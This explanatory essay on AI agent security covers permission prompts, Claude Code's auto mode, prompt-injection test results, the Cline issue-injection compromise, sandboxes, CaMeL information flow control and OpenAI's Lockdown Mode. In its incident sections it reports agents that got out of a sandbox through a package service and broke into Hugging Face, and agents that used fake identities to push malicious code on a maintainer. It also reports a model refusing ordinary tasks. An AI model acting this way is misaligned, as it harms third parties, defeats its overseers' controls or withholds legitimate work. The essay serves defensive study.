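In MCP, a server is a program that supplies tools, and a client is the part of the agent's software that connects to it. The client can send the server a list of "roots", the folders that matter for the current task.

The November 2025 Model Context Protocol specification stated that roots, the folders a client lists for a server, "define the boundaries of where servers can operate" in the file system. But it only recommended that servers respect those boundaries. A server running under a user's account could open any of that user's files, including those outside the listed folders.

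The July 2026 revision corrects the description of roots. Model Context Protocol's *Roots* (2026) calls the feature "informational guidance rather than an access-control mechanism" and says the protocol does not enforce it. In both versions, the server receives a list that it should respect, so the correction removed an impression of safety without reducing actual protection. The revision also deprecates roots, which will remain in the specification for at least another year. The project's proposal to drop them cites low adoption.

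A server can also attach annotations to its tools that indicate whether a tool only reads data, whether it may destroy something, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with outside systems. A client might skip the approval prompt for a tool labelled read-only. In a March post, Model Context Protocol (2026) warns that a server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway.

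The project's developers saw this problem before they adopted annotations. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use information that it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. They decided to call every annotation a hint and to require clients to distrust it unless they trust the server. If a tool has no annotations, clients are supposed to assume the worst, though they vary in how strictly they do this.

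That compromise makes sense for a company that runs its own servers, because it can trust its own annotations and use them to decide which actions need a prompt. Annotations on servers from elsewhere can still help people understand what a tool is meant to do, but guaranteeing that a tool can't leak data requires network controls or a sandbox, according to the post.

Tools that are each labeled truthfully can still be dangerous in combination. Willison (2026) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can access private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. A tool that searches email may be harmless in one session but dangerous in another where the agent also reads strangers' web pages and can post to the internet. Users often connect several servers at once, so they can assemble all three abilities without noticing. Whoever chooses an agent's tools therefore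 needs to consider the whole set.

### How people answer the prompts

When no rule settles a request, a person has to decide. A person can judge whether the action makes sense for the task, which a text pattern can't, but people soon stop looking closely, as they did with User Account Control. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts.

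A high approval rate isn't proof of carelessness, because most of the requests are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom a research vendor recruited and paid for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being studied. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm.

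Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier instead of the user reviews actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its performance didn't depend on the length of the session.

Anthropic also reports how often the testers and auto mode disagreed, which is enough to work out the full comparison:

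| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode for every command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they were less reliable on the commands for which a second check would have been most useful.

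The study probably somewhat understates how careful people are at work, because the testers weren't protecting their own code or their employer's systems. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. But a developer would have to be several times more careful than these testers to match auto mode. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, which is a more important limitation. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so a fair judgement also requires knowing how often auto mode blocks harmless commands. The closest figure Anthropic gives is from one customer, Gusto, where about 10% of sessions included a block of some kind.

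Users look more closely at plans than at individual permission requests. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. Likely reasons are that plans describe the work in terms users care about and come up much less often than requests to run a command.

Many users also arrange to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed every shell command and another 43% who allowed an interpreter, such as Python's, which permits nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permissions.

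Cursor has reached a similar conclusion about constant prompts. In May 2026, it deprecated its "Ask Every Time" mode, though users can still get the same behaviour with an empty allowlist.

### Auto mode

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans on 14 August 2026. Its classifier looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. When it blocks one, the agent usually finds another way to do the task or asks the user. Auto mode ignores allow rules so broad that they would let almost any command skip the classifier. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside destination.

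After blocking three requests in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The user, who is the weaker reviewer, then decides some of the most doubtful requests, but has more reason than usual to read a prompt that follows several blocks.

Auto mode seems well suited to preventing accidents. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and prompted the user for instructions. No attacker was involved, and a developer clicking through prompts could easily have missed the change of destination.

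Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users had chosen their own modes, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, searched harder for failures by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. It gave Anthropic some of the successful ones, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate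 fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic cautions that these attacks were unusually malicious and that the 7% figure doesn't apply to ordinary use. But a rate based on malicious attacks is the relevant one for assessing the risk from a deliberate attacker. Anthropic describes auto mode as part of defence in depth, acknowledges that it doesn't eliminate risk, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

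Willison accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to approve actions all day, but he wanted more independent evidence that it could stop prompt injection.

### What zero successes can show

Anthropic commissioned one outside test of prompt injection from Trajectory Labs, which built 72 scenarios, kept them from Anthropic, and ran each ten times. An attack succeeded if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex with a comparable automatic reviewer, 5.83% of attempts succeeded. OpenAI released a new version of that reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

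Zero successes don't mean a success rate of zero. If the attempts are independent, the usual 95% upper limit is the success rate p for which (1 − p)^n, the chance that all n attempts fail, is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 720, the limit is about 0.4%. If the true rate were any higher, the test would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. An attacker who could make 100 independent attempts at a 0.4% success rate would have about a one in three chance of succeeding at least once.

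But the ten runs of each scenario used the same attack in the same setting, so they may not have been independent. In the extreme case, each scenario either always works or never does, and the nine repeats add no information. Then n is 72 and the limit rises to about 4%, so up to one in 25 scenarios of the same general kind could contain an attack that works every time. The right limit is probably between the two limits.

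Neither figure covers other kinds of attack. The test used attacks tuned against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and not adapted to the newer models or to auto mode. Even without auto mode, an average of only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the newer Claude models, which would be two out of 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. The test is therefore better evidence about the models' training than about what auto mode adds.

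A failed attack can also mean that the attacker was weak. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested four automated services that companies use to look for flaws in their agents. It ran each service on 46 scenarios in ten real applications and checked independently whether the attacks had worked. The services' success rates ranged from 21.0% to 25.4%, and together they succeeded in 18 of the scenarios. A company that relied on any one of them could easily have concluded that its agent was secure when the test was just weak.

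On 27 August, less than two weeks after auto mode became the default, Willison wrote about an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. Rehberger said it worked 80% of the time against Opus 5 in auto mode.

### The Cline release of February 2026

Approval prompts don't help when an agent runs unattended. In December 2025, the makers of Cline, a popular coding agent, set up another agent to sort GitHub issues automatically. According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, this agent had permission to use the shell and to write and edit files. Any GitHub user could start it by opening an issue, and it read the issue's text.

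The workflow therefore let strangers put text in front of an agent that could run commands. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that a prompt injection in an issue could take control of the agent, making it a confused deputy like Tymshare's compiler. Snyk, a security company, describes how an attacker could then obtain the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline.

Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026. Cline fixed it on 9 February, within half an hour of Khan publishing his findings. It then replaced its credentials but failed to revoke one of the old ones properly. On 17 February, someone used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program, which stayed available for about eight hours.

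Cline's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) reports that the only change was a script that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source assistant. The same access would have let the attacker put malicious code on the computer of everyone who installed the altered version.

Cline's makers made several mistakes, including responding slowly and leaving a credential active. The easiest to avoid from the start was giving the agent more tools than it needed. Sorting issues only requires reading them and attaching labels. If the agent had been able to do only that, a hostile issue could have made it choose the wrong label, but not run a command.

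## Limits enforced outside the model

An agent can't use a tool it doesn't have, however persuasive a hostile message is. Developers now enforce similar limits in operating systems, in the services that agents call and in the software that carries out a model's plans. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work and finds the same idea under many names: agents are safer when the system's structure keeps its parts separate than when developers use a prompt to tell the model to keep them separate.

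A rule in a prompt may take effect only after the data it is meant to protect has reached the model. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, tested agents on data with protected fields. The fields reached the model in all 105 cases when the rule was only in the prompt, and in none when ordinary software applied it to each tool call and its result. But the software protected only the fields it was configured to protect, and values outside those fields got through in all seven cases that tested for this.

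Lee and Lee also cite an earlier test of tools connected through the Model Context Protocol. With only a prompt to restrain them, agents called unauthorised tools 48.5% to 68.5% of the time. Listing the permitted tools in the prompt reduced this to 4% to 37%, and hiding the other tools from the agents reduced it to zero.

### A hostile email

Suppose Nora asks an assistant to summarise her morning's email. The assistant can read her mailbox, send messages, browse the web and run code on her laptop. One message, from a stranger, contains hidden text telling the assistant to collect her confidential messages and forward them. A similar attack appears in the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers. It has four steps:

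1. The model reads the stranger's message.
2. It treats the hidden text as an instruction.
3. It collects confidential messages, or files from the laptop.
4. It sends them to the stranger.

Training a model to resist prompt injection is meant to stop step 2. Most limits outside the model are designed on the assumption that step 2 will sometimes succeed, so they stop step 3 or 4 instead.

### Sandboxes and virtual machines

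A coding agent's sandbox can use operating-system features such as Linux namespaces and Landlock, so that the kernel restricts every command the agent runs.

The restrictions usually cover files, processes and the network. Nora's assistant might be able to change files in one project folder but not open the folder that holds her SSH key. It can't interfere with her other programs or connect to the internet directly. Its requests have to go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards only the permitted ones.

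The kernel checks the actual file access, whichever program attempts it, which a text pattern in an allowlist can't do. The sandbox therefore stops step 3 for the files it covers, and step 4 if the assistant's code tries to contact the stranger's server. But if Nora's settings restrict only writing, the assistant can still read her key.

The sandbox does not protect her mailbox, because her messages are on her mail provider's server and the assistant has a legitimate tool for reading and sending them. If the hidden text causes the model to use that tool, the kernel handles the requests as ordinary traffic to the mail provider.

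A developer can instead give each task its own virtual machine. This avoids the shared kernel that makes containers a disputed boundary, and it keeps one task's files away from another's. Deleting the machine afterwards removes any program the attacker altered on it. But if the machine holds Nora's mail login, the attacker can misuse her account before the task ends.

An attack's effects can also outlast the machine. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and elsewhere, describes a flaw in ChatGPT's app for the Mac. A hostile document could plant instructions in the memory ChatGPT keeps about its user, and the app would then send the user's later conversations to the attacker. A fresh virtual machine wouldn't have removed these instructions, because they were stored in ChatGPT's memory.

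### Checks in the mail service

The mail provider can protect the mailbox by limiting what the assistant's login allows. If the login permits reading but not sending, the provider rejects the forwarded messages whatever the model outputs. The check runs on the provider's server, which neither the assistant nor the stranger controls.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests several such limits. The assistant could process mail only from trusted senders, which stops a stranger's message at step 1. It could access only part of the inbox, which limits step 3, or send mail only to approved recipients, which stops step 4 by email. Some developers also offer a "logged out" mode, in which an agent works without the user's credentials.

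A service can enforce only rules it can express in terms of its own operations. It can check a recipient's address, but it can't tell whether Nora wanted the message or a stranger's text caused it. It also can't easily apply a rule such as "don't share anything sensitive". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this a semantic gap between the level at which people state what they want and the level at which software has to enforce it.

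### How CaMeL keeps data out of the plan

Information flow control tracks where data came from and restricts where it can go. The mandatory labels in Jordan's 1987 guide were a form of it. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, applies it to the values an agent handles during a task.

CaMeL builds on a two-model design that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model reads the user's request and decides which tools to call, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison explains a flaw that the DeepMind researchers found in his design.

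Their example is a request to send Bob a document he asked for at a meeting, using the address in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, and the quarantined model extracts the address. But someone who tampers with the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address. The agent then follows its plan exactly and sends the document to the wrong person.

In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a short program before the notes are opened. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels each value with its source and the people who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, but unlike Hardy's capabilities, they don't grant access. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. An address taken from the notes counts as untrusted, so the interpreter can block the message or ask the user unless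 the policy allows that address.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, set out the rule for combining labels. Their co-authors include Mark Russinovich, who had explained User Account Control in 2007. If a value z comes from x and y, its label is

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

where ⊔ combines the restrictions of both. Anything derived from trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. If the labels list permitted readers, only people on both lists may read the result. Suppose Nora and Tom may read a budget, while Nora and her lawyer may read a contract. A summary of both can go only to Nora, and the interpreter will refuse to send it to Tom even if it happens to contain nothing from the contract.

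Under CaMeL, the plan for Nora's morning email is to fetch the messages, have the quarantined model summarise them and show her the result. The planning model never reads the stranger's text, so the text can't add a step that collects or sends anything, including her confidential messages. It may still cause the quarantined model to write a false summary of the new messages.

Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. The DeepMind researchers acknowledge this burden, and the risk that people asked to approve too many actions will approve everything. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through security policies himself.

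The interpreter can also have faults. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that CaMeL can miss information revealed by something a program doesn't do. Suppose a program changes a public value only when Nora's bank balance is low. If the value stays the same, her balance isn't low, but CaMeL marks the value as secret only when it changes. They also found that CaMeL didn't track what a blocked attempt reveals, which matters because the surrounding software can try again.

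Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and gave computer-checked proofs that its labels prevent such leaks. Roughly, data that an observer isn't allowed to see can't change the probabilities of what the observer does see, except through whether the program finishes. Nobody can prove anything comparable about whether a trained model will reveal a secret, because nobody can state precisely what the training guarantees.

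### What CaMeL costs

A plan written before the agent has seen any data can't cover every task. If Nora asks the assistant to do whatever her manager's email requests, the planner can't choose the right tools without the email's contents. The planner also needs the format of each tool's output in advance, so developers must document their tools more fully than usual.

Most measurements of how much these limits reduce an agent's usefulness use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in banking, office work, travel and the messaging service Slack, and with attacks hidden in the data. Kolluri and colleagues report that CaMeL and similar defences reduce the share of completed tasks by up to 30%.

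How much these limits reduce task completion depends heavily on the model. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reproduces CaMeL's published results for two models. With OpenAI's o4-mini-high, CaMeL completed between 62.5% and 81.4% of tasks in each of the four areas. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it completed about half the tasks in three areas but only 1.4% in travel. Only one of the 963 attacks against o4-mini-high succeeded, and none of those against Gemini did.

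*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports a lower completion rate for CaMeL. An adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The adaptation may have affected CaMeL's score. SecureClaw completed 59 tasks because it lets the model choose its next action after seeing the last result, but it stopped fewer attacks.

Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of banking tasks it completed. Their own agent, whose checks are always on, did about as well as CaMeL with its checks off. Attacks on their agent succeeded in two of 1,296 runs.

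CaMeL reduces task completion less for more capable models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 112 professional tasks in October. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They ran CaMeL without any data policies, so these figures exclude any further loss from policy checks.

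Kolluri and colleagues think the usual comparison is unfair because a protected agent gets no credit for a task that needs even one human approval, while an unprotected agent acts as though a person had approved everything. In practice, people running unprotected agents often have to approve any action with serious consequences. A fairer measure is the share of tasks an agent completes with at most k approvals, for different values of k.

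They also built Prudentia, an agent that takes the applicable policies into account when planning. Without any approvals, it completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES, the Microsoft system it extends. It also reduced the approvals needed by a factor of up to 1.9, partly by asking the user to vouch for a document once. If Nora's assistant has to carry out ten items from an emailed to-do list, she can approve the email instead of each action.

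That is an improvement, given how people respond to repeated prompts. It also makes a single careless approval more dangerous, because text Nora has approved can then direct the agent. If the email contains hidden instructions, she may not see them when she approves it.

### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each agent uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent fetched records, another sent messages and a third coordinated them. The coordinator treated the records as untrusted, but it put the summary it wanted sent inside its instruction to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole instruction as coming from its user, so hidden text in the records led it to send the data to an outsider as well.

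No agent had broken its own rules. The text lost the coordinator's label when it passed to another agent, much as Unix keeps no record of which program a file came from when another program run by the same user opens it. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending data, with its labels attached, separately from instructions.

They then tested the fix with 949 attacks per model. Without CaMeL, an average of 12.9% succeeded. With CaMeL in each agent, 0.2% succeeded, all because untrusted data had become part of another agent's instructions. With the fix, none succeeded. On the professional tasks, the fix lowered the share of work completed by a further 3.2 percentage points.

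### Permitted websites and Lockdown Mode

Many agents need some internet access, for instance to look up documentation, and a common compromise is to give them a list of permitted domains. OpenAI offers one for Codex, its coding agent, but still labels Codex's internet access an "Elevated Risk", according to *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026).

Data has leaked through permitted domains, including in the Anthropic product that InfoQ reported on. A domain name identifies a website but not the account that receives the data. An agent allowed to upload files to a storage service may be able to upload them to a stranger's account there.

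Permitted commands can have the same weakness. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a case in which Claude Code ran a harmless-looking network command without requesting approval, and the command's traffic could carry secrets to an attacker.

Developers can fix such rules. They can remove the site or command, allow only reading from a site, or have the proxy check that an upload goes to the user's own account. A request to read a page can still carry data in its address, so some developers also stop agents from automatically opening addresses that aren't already publicly indexed. Each fix blocks a route for every user, however the attacker words the attack.

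OpenAI went further with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that it introduced in ChatGPT for organisations in February 2026 and extended to personal accounts in June. The setting limits browsing to stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. It also turns off file downloads, agent mode and the research tool, and restricts images in replies, because fetching one from the web also sends a request out.

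These restrictions apply whatever the model decides. If Nora asks ChatGPT about a document that contains the stranger's hidden text, the text may still mislead the model, but Lockdown Mode blocks many of the ways her data could reach him. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* states that the setting doesn't prevent prompt injection and that an injected instruction could still cause a wrong answer. Willison (2026) wrote that the setting "looks really good to me".

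OpenAI doesn't guarantee that the setting prevents all data leaks. In workplaces with administrator-managed accounts, connected apps may stay available, and an app that can post or edit content can also leak data. OpenAI advises administrators to allow such actions only if they are confident that an attacker won't see the result. The setting doesn't affect Codex's internet access. On personal accounts, users can also switch it off for a single chat, and they may do so in a hurry.

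### Two incidents in July 2026

Two organisations that test AI models had serious incidents in the same month, in which agents attacked real systems or people on the internet without being told to. The agents at OpenAI broke through a limit, while at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) nobody had set the limit that would have stopped them.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software. It ran them as agents in sandboxes without internet access but let them use an internal service for installing software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents exploited vulnerabilities in this service to communicate with one another and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to their tasks, and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained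 administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

The sandbox blocked the agents' own connections, but the package service had internet access and could use it on their behalf. The service was another confused deputy. Because the checks on the agents' network access didn't cover it, the sandbox failed Saltzer and Schroeder's requirement of complete mediation. The service was also a large, general-purpose product, which made it a poor component for a barrier that people need to be able to analyse.

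OpenAI had some warning. Agents first got unauthorised internet access on 26 May, during training, and an internal team noticed some of this activity. But the people who responded to a package service outage in early July didn't know how significant it was. They rebuilt the service, and by 8 July the agents had found another way through. A security alert on 19 July led to the discovery of what the agents had done.

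The company treated the escape as a security fault. It tightened access to the package service and reported one of the vulnerabilities to the service's maker. It is also building sandboxes and network controls meant to hold even if an attacker compromises one supporting service.

AISI found its incident on 28 July. It had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, in virtual machines that isolated the agents from its other systems. It had given the agents open internet access to measure what they could do under realistic conditions, and had turned off the developers' cybersecurity classifiers.

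In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Seventeen of the actions came from Claude Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs (about a fifth), and two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions weren't independent, because most belonged to one sustained effort and some agents reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left behind.

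AISI emphasises that no agent escaped its sandbox or tried to. A stronger virtual machine would have made no difference, because the agents used a connection they were allowed to use. AISI hadn't told them not to deceive people online because it hadn't thought trained models needed that instruction. AISI already restricted network access in detail in its other evaluations, and now requires a reason for granting open access.

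OpenAI therefore had to repair a barrier whose purpose was clear, while AISI had to decide which websites an agent needed and what it should be allowed to do there. Testing the existing sandbox, however thoroughly, would not have prompted that decision.

### Can training ever be enough?

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component, as an operating system treats a program. It conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data. Its evidence is that attackers repeatedly defeated trained defences for image-recognition systems and keep defeating those for language models without much additional effort.

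This is an unproven conjecture. Christodorescu and colleagues explain why it is plausible in an earlier paper with several of the same authors. Attackers can exploit even rare failures, and they can search systematically for inputs that look harmless to people but change the model's behaviour.

David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reached a similar conclusion by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Sending commands and data separately worked against SQL injection, and CaMeL comes closest to that remedy. It leaves the model unchanged and keeps untrusted text away from the part of the system that plans.

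Johann Rehberger, one of Christodorescu's co-authors, borrows the term "normalisation of deviance" from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who used it to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. People depart from a safe practice, nothing bad happens, and the departure comes to seem normal. Rehberger sees the same pattern when companies trust agents more because no attack has succeeded yet. AISI's incident fits this description. Open internet access had seemed an acceptable risk with earlier models, and AISI admits that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as the models improved.

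Developers also have good evidence for trained defences. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did. The Frontier Model Forum warns that approval prompts may create an "illusion of oversight" if users click through them. A trained defence is the better choice if the realistic alternative is a tired person.

Newer models also resist many attacks on their own. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested models without CaMeL and found that none of the 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, 1.5% succeeded against Claude Fable 5, and 36.1% succeeded against the older GPT-4.1. They caution that GPT-5.5's result may reflect weak attacks, because in large tests, attacks that adapt to the model have succeeded against every frontier model tried.

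OpenAI's investigation found that the software and system prompt used in ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test. But these measures don't physically prevent a compromise, and even at a very low rate, some can still happen over thousands of runs. Some of OpenAI's agents declined to join the attack on Hugging Face, and the others went ahead without them.

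The developers also argue that strict limits make agents less useful. CaMeL's results support this, as does the list of features that Lockdown Mode turns off. OpenAI says most users don't need the setting. Because fixed limits alone may reduce usefulness too much, the Frontier Model Forum recommends combining them with trained defences. But trained caution can also make agents less useful. Fable 5 scored comparatively poorly on Peters-Gill and colleagues' ordinary tasks because it often refused them, perhaps because it identified the benchmark as a test of attacks.

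*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that trained resistance reduces attacks, and it supports using both training and outside limits. The developers' comparison with human reviewers is compatible with the paper's conjecture, since a model can be much better than a person at spotting attacks and still miss some. The two sides differ over how much authority an agent should have when its training is the only defence against an attacker. The case for an outside limit is much stronger when an action can't be undone, such as publishing a customer's records, because the attacker needs to succeed only once.

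A limit enforced outside the model still needs a policy to define it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that nobody can yet reliably translate an ordinary request into a precise policy. If a language model writes the policy after reading untrusted text, an attacker can try to influence the policy instead of the action. CaMeL avoids this by writing the plan before reading untrusted text, but that also prevents it from doing some of the tasks people want.

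A further objection is that sufficiently capable agents will break out of any container, as OpenAI's did. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the escape resulted from specific faults, which engineers can find and fix. This argument is persuasive for the package service, but it doesn't show that engineers will find the next fault before an agent does.

Limits outside the model do have an advantage when they need repair. If a developer narrows what a rule allows in ordinary software, and the software enforces it correctly, everything the old rule blocked stays blocked. Retraining doesn't guarantee this, and Anthropic's improved classifier for auto mode missed a few attacks that the old one had caught.
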